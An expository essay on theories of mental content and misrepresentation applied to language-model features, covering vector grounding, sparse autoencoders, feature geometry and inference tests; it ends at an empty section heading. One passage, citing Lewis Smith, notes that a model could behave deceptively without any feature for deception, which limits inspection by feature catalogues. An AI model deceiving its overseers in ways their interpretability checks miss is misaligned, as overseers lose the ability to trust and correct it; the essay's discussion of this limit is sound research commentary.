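The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Here, the entropy of whether an animal is a dog is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether DOG is active reduces this to 0.36 bits, so the two share 0.61 bits of information.

| Candidate content | How often it is present when DOG is active | Information shared with DOG |
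|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80% | 0.61 bits |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 100% | 1 bit |
| Animal | 100% | 0 bits |

By either measure, "dog or fox at dusk" does better than "dog".

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried twice to avoid this result, and Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents the two attempts as a dilemma. In 1981 Dretske required a perfect correlation between a state and what it represents, but only while the animal was learning. If the kitten met dogs and no foxes during that time, DOG means dog, and applying it to a fox later is an error. Buckner objects that animals make mistakes while they are learning and may go on learning all their lives. Fodor had also pointed out that a fox at dusk would have activated the state during the learning period, so the correlation with dogs was perfect only because no such fox came along.

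Dretske's later theory, from 1988, distinguishes what triggers a piece of behaviour from what explains why a state controls that behaviour. A fox triggers the cat's climb today, but DOG came to control climbing because, when the kitten was learning, DOG indicated something that made climbing worthwhile. Indicating that thing became DOG's function. This allows for errors, even during learning. The difficulty is that DOG indicated several things to different degrees, since dogs, dangerous animals and dog-shaped outlines all correlated with being chased. Similarly, in Buckner's example, a state that makes a bird peck might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, or a small dark moving speck. Simple reward learning depends only on how closely each of these correlates with the reward.

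### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed his own answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He compared what would happen if each connection were broken. If the cat learned to look for a fox's bushy tail, foxes at dusk would stop activating DOG, but dogs would still activate it. If dogs stopped activating DOG, foxes would stop too, because they activate it only by resembling dogs. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs, but not the other way around. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and concluded that DOG means dog.

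The result depends on how we imagine the connection with dogs being broken. If breeders made every dog look like a sheep, dogs would no longer activate DOG, but foxes at dusk still would. Both connections seem to depend on the outline, so the theory may imply that DOG means "dog-shaped thing". Fodor replied that a person can also come to think of a dog because of a bark, a paw print or a vet's bill. These have no appearance in common, so the dog is the only thing all the connections could depend on. This is a good reply for people, and perhaps for cats, which can also hear and smell dogs. But if a detector responds only to a single outline, the theory implies that it refers to the outline. A network's feature may be somewhere between these cases. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, responds to both text and pictures.

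Critics have also asked why the dependence should be asymmetric. The natural explanation is that the cat mistakes foxes for dogs, but this assumes that DOG means dog, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

### Millikan and functions from selection

Ruth Garrett Millikan's theory starts from biological functions. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, illustrates them with the standard example of the heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic.

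On Millikan's account, what DOG means depends on what had to be true for the behaviour it produces to succeed in the past. If climbing helped the cat's ancestors by keeping them away from dogs, and foxes never harmed them, then climbing to escape a fox did not help preserve the state. DOG therefore means dog, and its activations in response to foxes at dusk are errors, however often they occur. When a false alarm does little harm and a missed dog may be fatal, most of a state's activations could be errors. For the same reason, a feature that is usually active on unrelated text could still have the content given in its label.

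If foxes did attack cats, climbing would have helped against them too, and DOG would mean something like "animal that attacks cats". Dusk would not be part of that meaning, because a fox is just as dangerous at noon. On Millikan's theory, then, what DOG means depends on what harmed the cat's ancestors, which a theory based on correlation leaves out.

A commenter on the dialogue objects to a similar case, in which someone's "horse" state responds to a cow at night. If none of this person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against the response, so the state might be a good detector of horses and of cows at night. Millikan's theory can exclude cows at night without such selection, because they do not help to explain why the state exists. The theory has more trouble choosing between descriptions that fit all the past successes equally well. Millikan holds that a frog's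 state represents food when it snaps at a fly, whereas Karen Neander, who also defends teleosemantics, argued that it represents something small, dark and moving.

### Buckner and later corrections

Buckner instead looks to future learning. A state represents whatever it tends to correlate with more closely as the animal learns from its failed predictions. The cat in the tree expects the animal below to bark and give chase, but the fox trots past. If such surprises gradually make DOG respond to dogs and ignore foxes, DOG already meant dog when the cat made the mistake. If the cat is never surprised, Buckner's theory gives us no reason to call its response to foxes an error.

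An advantage of Buckner's theory is that the cat itself can detect the error, without anyone knowing the cat's ancestry. The theory is harder to apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed while people use it. A correction may affect the model's processing within a conversation, but it does not change the model's features for the next one. Buckner also assigns contents at the level of the whole agent, so the theory would need extending before it could be used to determine what a single direction in a network represents.

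### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies Harnad's question about symbols to the vectors inside language models. It begins by distinguishing five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
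| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, so that both mean the same by it |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

Only referential grounding gives an item its reference without a human interpreter. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open what the second one refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same objection to Harnad's solution. Connecting the word "horse" to a sensory pattern doesn't explain what makes the pattern represent horses. Harnad could answer that horses cause the pattern, but then the causal relation determines the reference, and he faces the disjunction problem.

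The argument changed before its publication in February 2026. The abstract of the 2023 version singled out models fine-tuned on human feedback. The published version claims more generally that language models can meet two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from teleosemantics:

1. The system's internal states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world.
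2. A history of selection has given those states the function of carrying this information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Rhee, rely on the causal chain from the world through people's writing to the model. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict text. Their main argument concerns the training that follows. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, judges choose the better of two answers, and training then reduces:

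L = −ln σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is the amount by which this training has raised the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability, and Δ₋ is the same for the rejected answer. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, Δ₊ and Δ₋ are both zero and L is 0.69. With β = 1, L falls to 0.13 once Δ₊ exceeds Δ₋ by 2. If the judges choose the more accurate answer each time, training preserves internal states that help the model give accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and that a model can have them even if it sometimes gets the facts wrong.

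As in the example of Poland moving its capital, this training rewards what the judges believe. If a judge wrongly prefers the false answer, a model that favours the true one by 2 has a loss of 2.13, and training pushes it towards the false one. This brings back the disjunction problem, because a feature's function might be to track dogs or to track what the judges believe to be dogs. A defender could answer, following Millikan, that the judges' approval is only the means of selection, and that the states persisted because the judges were usually right. That answer is reasonable for dogs, but less so for subjects the judges often got wrong.

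More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough by itself. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that indicated whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they edited the activations to switch a piece's owner, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

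The argument's proponents acknowledge that Othello is an unusually favourable case. The rules are fixed and the moves so far determine the whole board, so the written record can't misrepresent the position the way ordinary text can misrepresent its subject.

On this account, two identical networks can differ in content because their histories differ. Suppose someone fills a network with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the copy's states would represent nothing, although it would write the same sentences as the trained model. A short period of further training could begin to give those states functions. Jumbly Grindrod thought it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should make the difference between meaning and its absence. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, similarly, that this stage may add little to a model's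 abilities but changes what counts as success.

### Why images and bodies are not enough

If reference depends on having the right history, adding a camera does not by itself produce it. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this task selects for states that track anything beyond what the matching requires. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new functions from being connected to a body.

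Other systems do learn from what the robot achieves. RT-2 is a model trained on images and text and then on robot actions. In a later post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as further examples. Training preserves some states in these systems because those states help the robot achieve a particular result. This is much closer to the cat's case than training on a judge's preference between two answers.

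Anyone who accepts the condition about selection should accept their claim that images and bodies are not sufficient for reference. Their other claim, that images and bodies are not necessary, follows only if training on text and human preferences can give a state the right function, which their critics deny.

### Harnad's and Cojocariu's objections

Harnad replied to the abstract of the 2023 version. He accepts that people can learn the meanings of most words from other words, but denies that anyone could learn all of them that way. Blind people who learn about colour from sighted people relate what they are told to their own experiences, such as touch and sound, but a language model has no such experiences. Harnad thinks a model's words would mean something to the model itself only if it could recognise and handle the things that at least a basic set of those words refer to, as an autonomous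 robot might.

This weakens the comparison with uranium. People who have never encountered uranium have encountered metals and heavy things, so the example shows that some of a person's representations can depend entirely on testimony, not that all of them can. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference. But Harnad also asks for understanding, which they do not claim models have. Cells in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them.

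Harnad adds that vectors are just more symbols, since a computer manipulates numbers without regard to what they mean. He is right that the numbers are arbitrary, since engineers can often rotate all the vectors in a layer and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the output. This is a version of McDermott's renaming test. But being able to rename a token does not show that it lacks a referent. Training also determines how the vectors are related to one another, which a programmer does not do for symbols by choosing the letters in CANARY.

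Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models. The theory became credible through cases such as the frog. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects them. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing suitable text. When raters reward accuracy, they judge it by their own contact with the world, so the model's standard of success comes from them.

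Borrowing the standard does not seem to be the main problem. When a handler trains a dog to find explosives, the dog's response to the smell can come to represent explosives, even though the handler decides when to reward the dog and may know where the explosives are only from the label on a box. The dog differs from the model in that explosives affect its nose.

Cojocariu's second argument concerns this difference. The frog's detector stops responding when the fly leaves, whereas fires in the world have affected a language model only through what people wrote about them. Cojocariu describes this as causal ancestry without causal coupling. In a thought experiment, settlers on Mars bring a model trained on Earth. Their own use of "outside" changes as they get used to a lethal atmosphere, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air until somebody trains it on what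 they write. This prediction is doubtful, since a current model that knew where its users were would not give this advice. Unlike the settlers, though, it would still have to learn this from text.

Whether reference requires coupling is less clear. We can refer to Napoleon, though nobody alive is coupled to him. Cojocariu also argues that a photograph of a cat preserves the cat's structure and has the right causal history, yet does not refer to the cat. But a passport photograph is of one particular person, even if a twin looks exactly the same, so this example may support causal ancestry. The argument from coupling is stronger as an account of which representations are basic, meaning that they do not depend on others. If all other representations must eventually depend on basic ones, a text-trained model has no basic ones of its own, and the people who wrote the texts have to supply them.

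### Do models solve the problem or avoid it?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a user would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if:

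P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Experience also connects people's situation directly to the world, and the model's route has no such connection. Floridi and colleagues infer that models have not solved the problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the model's access to the world is indirect. They are asking whether its states have content of their own, even if the model had help acquiring it. The diagram that Floridi and colleagues use does not answer this question. It shows a user's interpretation turning the model's output into claims about the world, and it would look the same whether or not the states behind the output already had content. Philosophers have had the same disagreement about words, over whether an inherited relation counts as reference.

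### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman asks a more basic question, which is whether language models use representations at all or only look up stored responses. On Yetman's account, a system's internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, so that small changes in conditions make no difference.
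- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman argues that some models do more than look up answers. Li and colleagues withheld a quarter of the possible Othello games from a network's training, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests that included the withheld games. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed the pairings but kept the relations between colours, the figure was 36%.

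These results are good evidence of internal structure that the models use, but the four conditions do not solve the disjunction problem. The cat's state carries information about dogs, and the cat uses it to climb away from them. The state carries even more information about whether either a dog or a fox at dusk is present, and the cat climbs away from both just as reliably. DOG therefore seems to represent both, and the conditions do not make applying DOG to a fox a mistake. Yetman leaves open what models represent, including whether they represent only text.

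Jacqueline Harding proposed a further condition in 2023, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Yetman rejects it because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map of Toronto will get lost, and one who stays on the highways can succeed with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman is right about this, but Harding's condition requires only that errors be possible. We also need some reason to count the second map as a map of Toronto's other streets before we can say it is wrong about them.

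### Misrepresentation in interpretability

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* argues that interpretability research has the same gap. Researchers often look for a direction that is active exactly when a horse is present. Suppose a network cleaning up a noisy picture of a cow at night processes it as a picture of a horse. The direction that really represents horses will be active, so researchers may reject it or conclude that it has several unrelated meanings. The dialogue recommends finding out what training selected the direction for, as well as what activates it.

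That would be hard to do, because training improves the network as a whole. One commenter points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components for odd mixtures such as "horse or cow at night or submarine", as long as it combined them correctly. Another notes that the mistake may come from the researcher's method of finding features, or that later layers may correct it.

A third commenter suggests testing the predictions that follow from a state. If activity in the supposed horse direction leads to a confident prediction that a horse will appear when the light comes on, and the animal is a cow, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction is split evenly between a brown coat and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may describe the state accurately. Researchers can run this test by intervening on a feature, without reconstructing the network's training. The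 test resembles Buckner's proposal but does not require the network to learn from the error. However, a text-trained model predicts what comes next in a text, so a wrong prediction may show only that the writer described the animal differently.

The mixed description might also be correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give a model's states contents that match no human concept. If grouping dogs with foxes at dusk helped a model to predict text, training may have preserved a feature for that group. A researcher who mislabelled the feature "dog" would then wrongly count its response to those foxes as the model's error.

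## Whether learned features are parts of meaning

Katz and Fodor wanted to build the senses of many words from a limited stock of simple parts, which they called semantic markers. Sparse autoencoders might find such a stock inside a neural network, since they rebuild each list of activations from a few directions that recur across many texts. The parts need not match English words. A feature for "dog or fox at dusk" could be one of them, if the network built other contents from it.

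In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

### Taking the "Einstein" feature apart

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. The first had found 49,152 directions in the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The second learned to rebuild each of these from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It rebuilt the "Einstein" direction from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

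"Scientist" and "German" could be semantic markers in a dictionary entry for Einstein, but the capital E belongs to the spelling of the name. The "rugby" feature contained references to Ireland, and the feature for the Android operating system contained Californian cities. Katz and Fodor kept facts like these out of a word's sense. Learning to predict text doesn't require a network to separate them from meaning, so the parts of its features are closer to a word's associations than to its definition.

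The parts also leave out a lot, accounting for only 55% of the variation among the original directions. In another test, a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the wrong candidates were random features, and descriptions such as "scientist" and "Germany" would distinguish Einstein from rugby more easily than from Max Planck.

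To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took features from an autoencoder with 1,536 features and added them, one at a time, to an autoencoder with 768. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information. Others improved it, showing that the smaller autoencoder had missed something. The researchers compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder.

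A larger autoencoder can fill such gaps, but it may also learn compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with room for nine could instead learn one feature for each combination. If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, a blue square needs two features of strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good. Replacing simple parts with compounds therefore lowers the training loss.

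Comparing directions can also make two features seem more closely connected than they are in use. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is their cosine similarity, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with a similarity of 0.6 that are never active together score zero. An overlap between the directions for "Einstein" and "Germany" therefore doesn't show that the network combines the two.

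### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several specific features replace a general one, typically in a larger autoencoder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Instead of one feature for words starting with L, they found one for the capital letter and another for the lowercase letter. This does little harm, because the two features together still cover words starting with L.

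Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the first-letter information as a small "starts with S" component of its direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component.

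This happens for the same reason as with the blue square. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can use one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the feature for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers.

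In Katz's notation, a reader can see that canaries are birds because the tree for "canary" contains the tree for "bird". An autoencoder's "bird" feature might stay inactive on canaries because the "canary" feature has absorbed it. The inclusion would then show up in the features' directions rather than in which features are active.

### Inclusion as a right angle

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose a precise relation between such directions. They consider only a model's last step, when it scores each token. The score is the dot product of the final activations and a vector for that token, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

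They define inclusion by sets of tokens. If Y(w) is the set of tokens with attribute w, then z is subordinate to w when Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). For example, bird is subordinate to animal because every token for a bird is also a token for an animal. A vector ℓ_w represents w if adding it to the final activations makes tokens with that attribute more probable without changing their relative odds. Adding the vector for animal, for instance, should not favour birds over mammals.

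Adding ℓ_animal raises each token's score by the dot product of ℓ_animal with that token's vector. The odds among animals stay the same only if this number is the same for every animal. Whatever distinguishes birds from other animals must then be at right angles to ℓ_animal:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

For example, if ℓ_animal = (2, 0) and ℓ_bird = (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1) and the product is 0. If we swap the two concepts, the product is (2, 1) · (0, −1) = −1. So the relation holds in only one direction, as hyponymy does.

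Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated vectors for the categories in Gemma 2B and found the predicted right angles between the vector for a category and the vectors for what its subcategories add. When they replaced the true parent with a random category, the angles were far from 90 degrees. They also found that adding the vector that leads from plants to animals raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the change varied between pairs of words (standard deviation 1.2).

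*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that the right angles appear almost everywhere. Its tests found them for nonsense categories of unrelated words, and for a model with random token vectors. Joy and sadness were also nearly at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This is partly because Park and colleagues first transform the space in a way that pushes most token vectors towards right angles.

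A small case shows how the relation can arise without any meaning. Suppose six tokens have vectors **a** to **f**, each of length 1 and all at right angles. We call the first three "bleggs" and the first one a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then ℓ_blegg = (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3 and ℓ_lant = **a**. The product ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theorem requires. (The critique adds the three vectors without dividing by three, which would make the product −2, but its point holds with the averages.)

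Park and colleagues ran a control that partly answers this. They shuffled the vectors among the words, and the right angles remained, which supports the critics. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a subcategory's sample no longer lay inside its parent's. The right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. A vector estimated from some animals also fits animals left out of the estimate, and this fit depends on meaning. It is good evidence that the model groups animals together, but the right angle adds little to that evidence.

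The grouping may come from how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, as when "tree" occurs more often with "plant" than with "organism". They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, vectors learned from such statistics separate plants from animals along one main direction of variation and birds from fish along a weaker one. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method than a language model. A network can therefore acquire the pattern without a special mechanism for handling kinds.

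The researchers took the categories in these experiments from WordNet, so the results do not show that a model builds "bird" out of "animal" plus something else. But Park and colleagues suggest that autoencoders would be better used to find differences such as ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal, which would be much closer to semantic markers than the whole vector for "bird".

### Different starting points, different features

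Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a number called a seed. If a network had one correct set of parts, the seed should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity, once using the detection directions and once using the rebuilding directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

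| Model | Features per autoencoder | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |

Even when nine autoencoders were trained on the smaller model from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the feature strengths agreed more across seeds than those that keep only the *K* largest. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of the first type found that they shared more than 90% of their features.

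Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations about equally well using different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. One trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the other. For an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts.

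Ghosh and colleagues also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement less serious. The features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction, and they lie in small subspaces that recur from one seed to the next. Similarly, we can describe positions on a flat map by distances north and east or north-east and north-west, and neither pair of directions is the correct one. If the finding is right, some of the stable units are groups of directions, and a label for a single direction within such a group describes an arbitrary choice.

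### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best defence of a fixed stock of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model represents any text as a sum of at most *K* directions from a set of *M*, called atoms, and that the atoms occur in every combination and in many proportions. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other set of directions can describe every text exactly with fewer than *K* at a time, and that a set with fewer than *M* directions must use at least 2*K* for some texts.

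They illustrate the pressure towards simple parts with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save effort when describing that scene, but describing a tree on its own would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are therefore more useful.

The nine features for coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem, even though they describe a blue square with one feature instead of two, because they work only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If the strength of blue could vary while the shape stayed the same, no single direction would fit every blue square. The assumption about combinations also fails for hierarchies, because no text is about a canary without being about a bird. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have a separate theorem for hierarchies.

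They predict from these theorems that a small autoencoder will find the most common atoms, and that larger ones will keep those and add rarer ones. General features that disappear through splitting should therefore return in a large enough autoencoder. This holds only if researchers allow roughly the right number of features to be active at once.

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, using autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features found at a size of 4,096 had matches at every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly produced no shared features. They also looked at hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Autoencoders of the two largest sizes recovered every level best, and some general features became harder to find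 at middle sizes but returned at larger ones.

These results are strong evidence that autoencoders do not divide the activations arbitrarily. They are better evidence for a stable core of features than for a complete set, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the number in the largest autoencoder. Recurrence at every size also doesn't show that a feature is simple, since an "Einstein" feature could recur and still have parts.

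### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if there are atoms, they may not be all that a network represents. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis were true, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe a model, and inspectors could search the catalogue for anything dangerous. Smith accepts the weak hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt the strong one.

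We have no standard for what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" might be simple, or it might be a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" raises the same question. An autoencoder with enough features could have a separate feature for every text it was trained on. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives every number its own unrelated name, and so loses the system that makes numbers useful.

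A direction might also have a clear function without representing anything in the text. Programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step, and a network could have something similar. Someone who looked only at the texts on which the counter was active would probably not work out its purpose. In other cases, a feature's role may depend on which computation is using it, so no single label would fit every use.

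Smith's broadest reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. Suppose a chess program chooses a move because a search through a vast number of positions favoured it. Some part of the program represents the decision, but there may be no part that represents the reason. Similarly, a model might behave deceptively without having a feature for deception.

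Smith argues that this is possible but does not show that language models hold much of their knowledge this way. Still, anyone who wants to certify a model from a list of its features has to rule the possibility out. The experiments by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg cannot do so, because they examine how stable the features found by autoencoders are, not how much of a model's behaviour those features explain.

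Researchers can still use features to find particular things. We can divide a country into provinces or into river basins, and each division is useful for some purposes. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task. Researchers still need to test what a feature is useful for. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each of 512 very active features in Pythia 70M an artificial counterpart with similar statistics but no connection to whether a film review was positive. The test selected 129 features that predicted the reviews clearly better than their counterparts, with an expected error rate of at most 10%. Enkhbayar goes too far in calling the rest noise or spurious correlations, since a feature for French text could be genuine without predicting a reviewer's opinion.

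### Does the Markerese objection apply?

Lewis's complaint that semantic markers only translate English into another language applies to the labels on features. If we explain "Einstein" as "scientist" plus "Germany" plus "famous person", we have only replaced one English label with others.

The features themselves take part in the model's processing whether or not anyone reads their labels. The "short" feature becomes active when the word appears, and switching it off changes the model's answer. A printed marker, by contrast, does nothing until someone applies the rules. In a program that applied Katz and Fodor's rules, the markers would have causes and effects too, but a programmer would have chosen which words activate them. Training produces a feature's connections without anyone choosing them, so researchers can discover what the feature responds to and find that its label is wrong.

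Lewis's original objection therefore does not apply to features, but a narrower version does. In a model trained only on text, the connections run from words to words. Whether these connections also make a feature refer to canaries depends on the causal and functional theories of reference, and breaking the feature into parts would not settle the question.

Learned features have no fixed stock of parts, but this matters less for reference than it would have for Katz and Fodor's theory. In a theory of markers, "bachelor" can apply to bachelors only if its simplest parts already apply to something. A compound feature, however, has its own connections, as when the "Einstein" feature responds to passages about Einstein. Researchers can study what it does there without first deciding whether "scientist" is one of its parts.

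## Whether learned representations support the right inferences

A feature can respond to all the right texts without contributing to any inference the model makes from them. Bar-Hillel complained that dictionaries leave out the inferences that belong to meaning, and his examples can be used to test a trained network. If ward A is warmer than B, and B is warmer than C, the network should infer that A is warmer than C. If Ann bought a car from Bob, it should infer that Bob sold one to Ann. If birds have wings, it should infer that canaries do.

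Current language models answer all three questions correctly, but because the words are so familiar, the models may only be repeating conclusions from their training texts. Researchers therefore invent words and people. They either put the premises in the prompt, the text to which the model responds, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on sentences that state the premises. After fine-tuning, the question does not repeat the premises, so the model has to answer from its weights.

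### Bar-Hillel's inferences in nonsense words

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on all three kinds of inference. They tested transitivity with inclusion between kinds. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. They wrote 69 training examples of this sort and compared the probabilities the model gave to six possible conclusions. Fine-tuning did better than guessing, and putting the premises in the prompt did much better.

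The fine-tuned model may have succeeded partly by association, since "troff" occurs with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp". This shortcut gives wrong answers when "some" replaces "all". For example, some pets are birds and some birds are penguins, but it doesn't follow that any pets are penguins.

The test of converses used a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more" in place of "less". Putting the training examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin.

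To test inferences about hyponymy, Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. They spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. If gruds are abmes (dogs are mammals) and abmes are rony (mammals are warm-blooded), the model should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answers were properties of other categories in the hierarchy, so the model could not succeed just by recognising a familiar property. Overall, models did moderately better with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

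The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the wider category. Fine-tuned models did poorly on these, and putting documents in the prompt barely helped. The five-line knowledge base passes an equivalent test easily. If we add SISKIN IS-A BIRD, we can infer from its rule for HAS that siskins have wings. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gemini had to find the relevant sentences in a large collection of documents, but it shows that a handwritten rule applies to any new kind as soon as it is added.

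### Chains and scales

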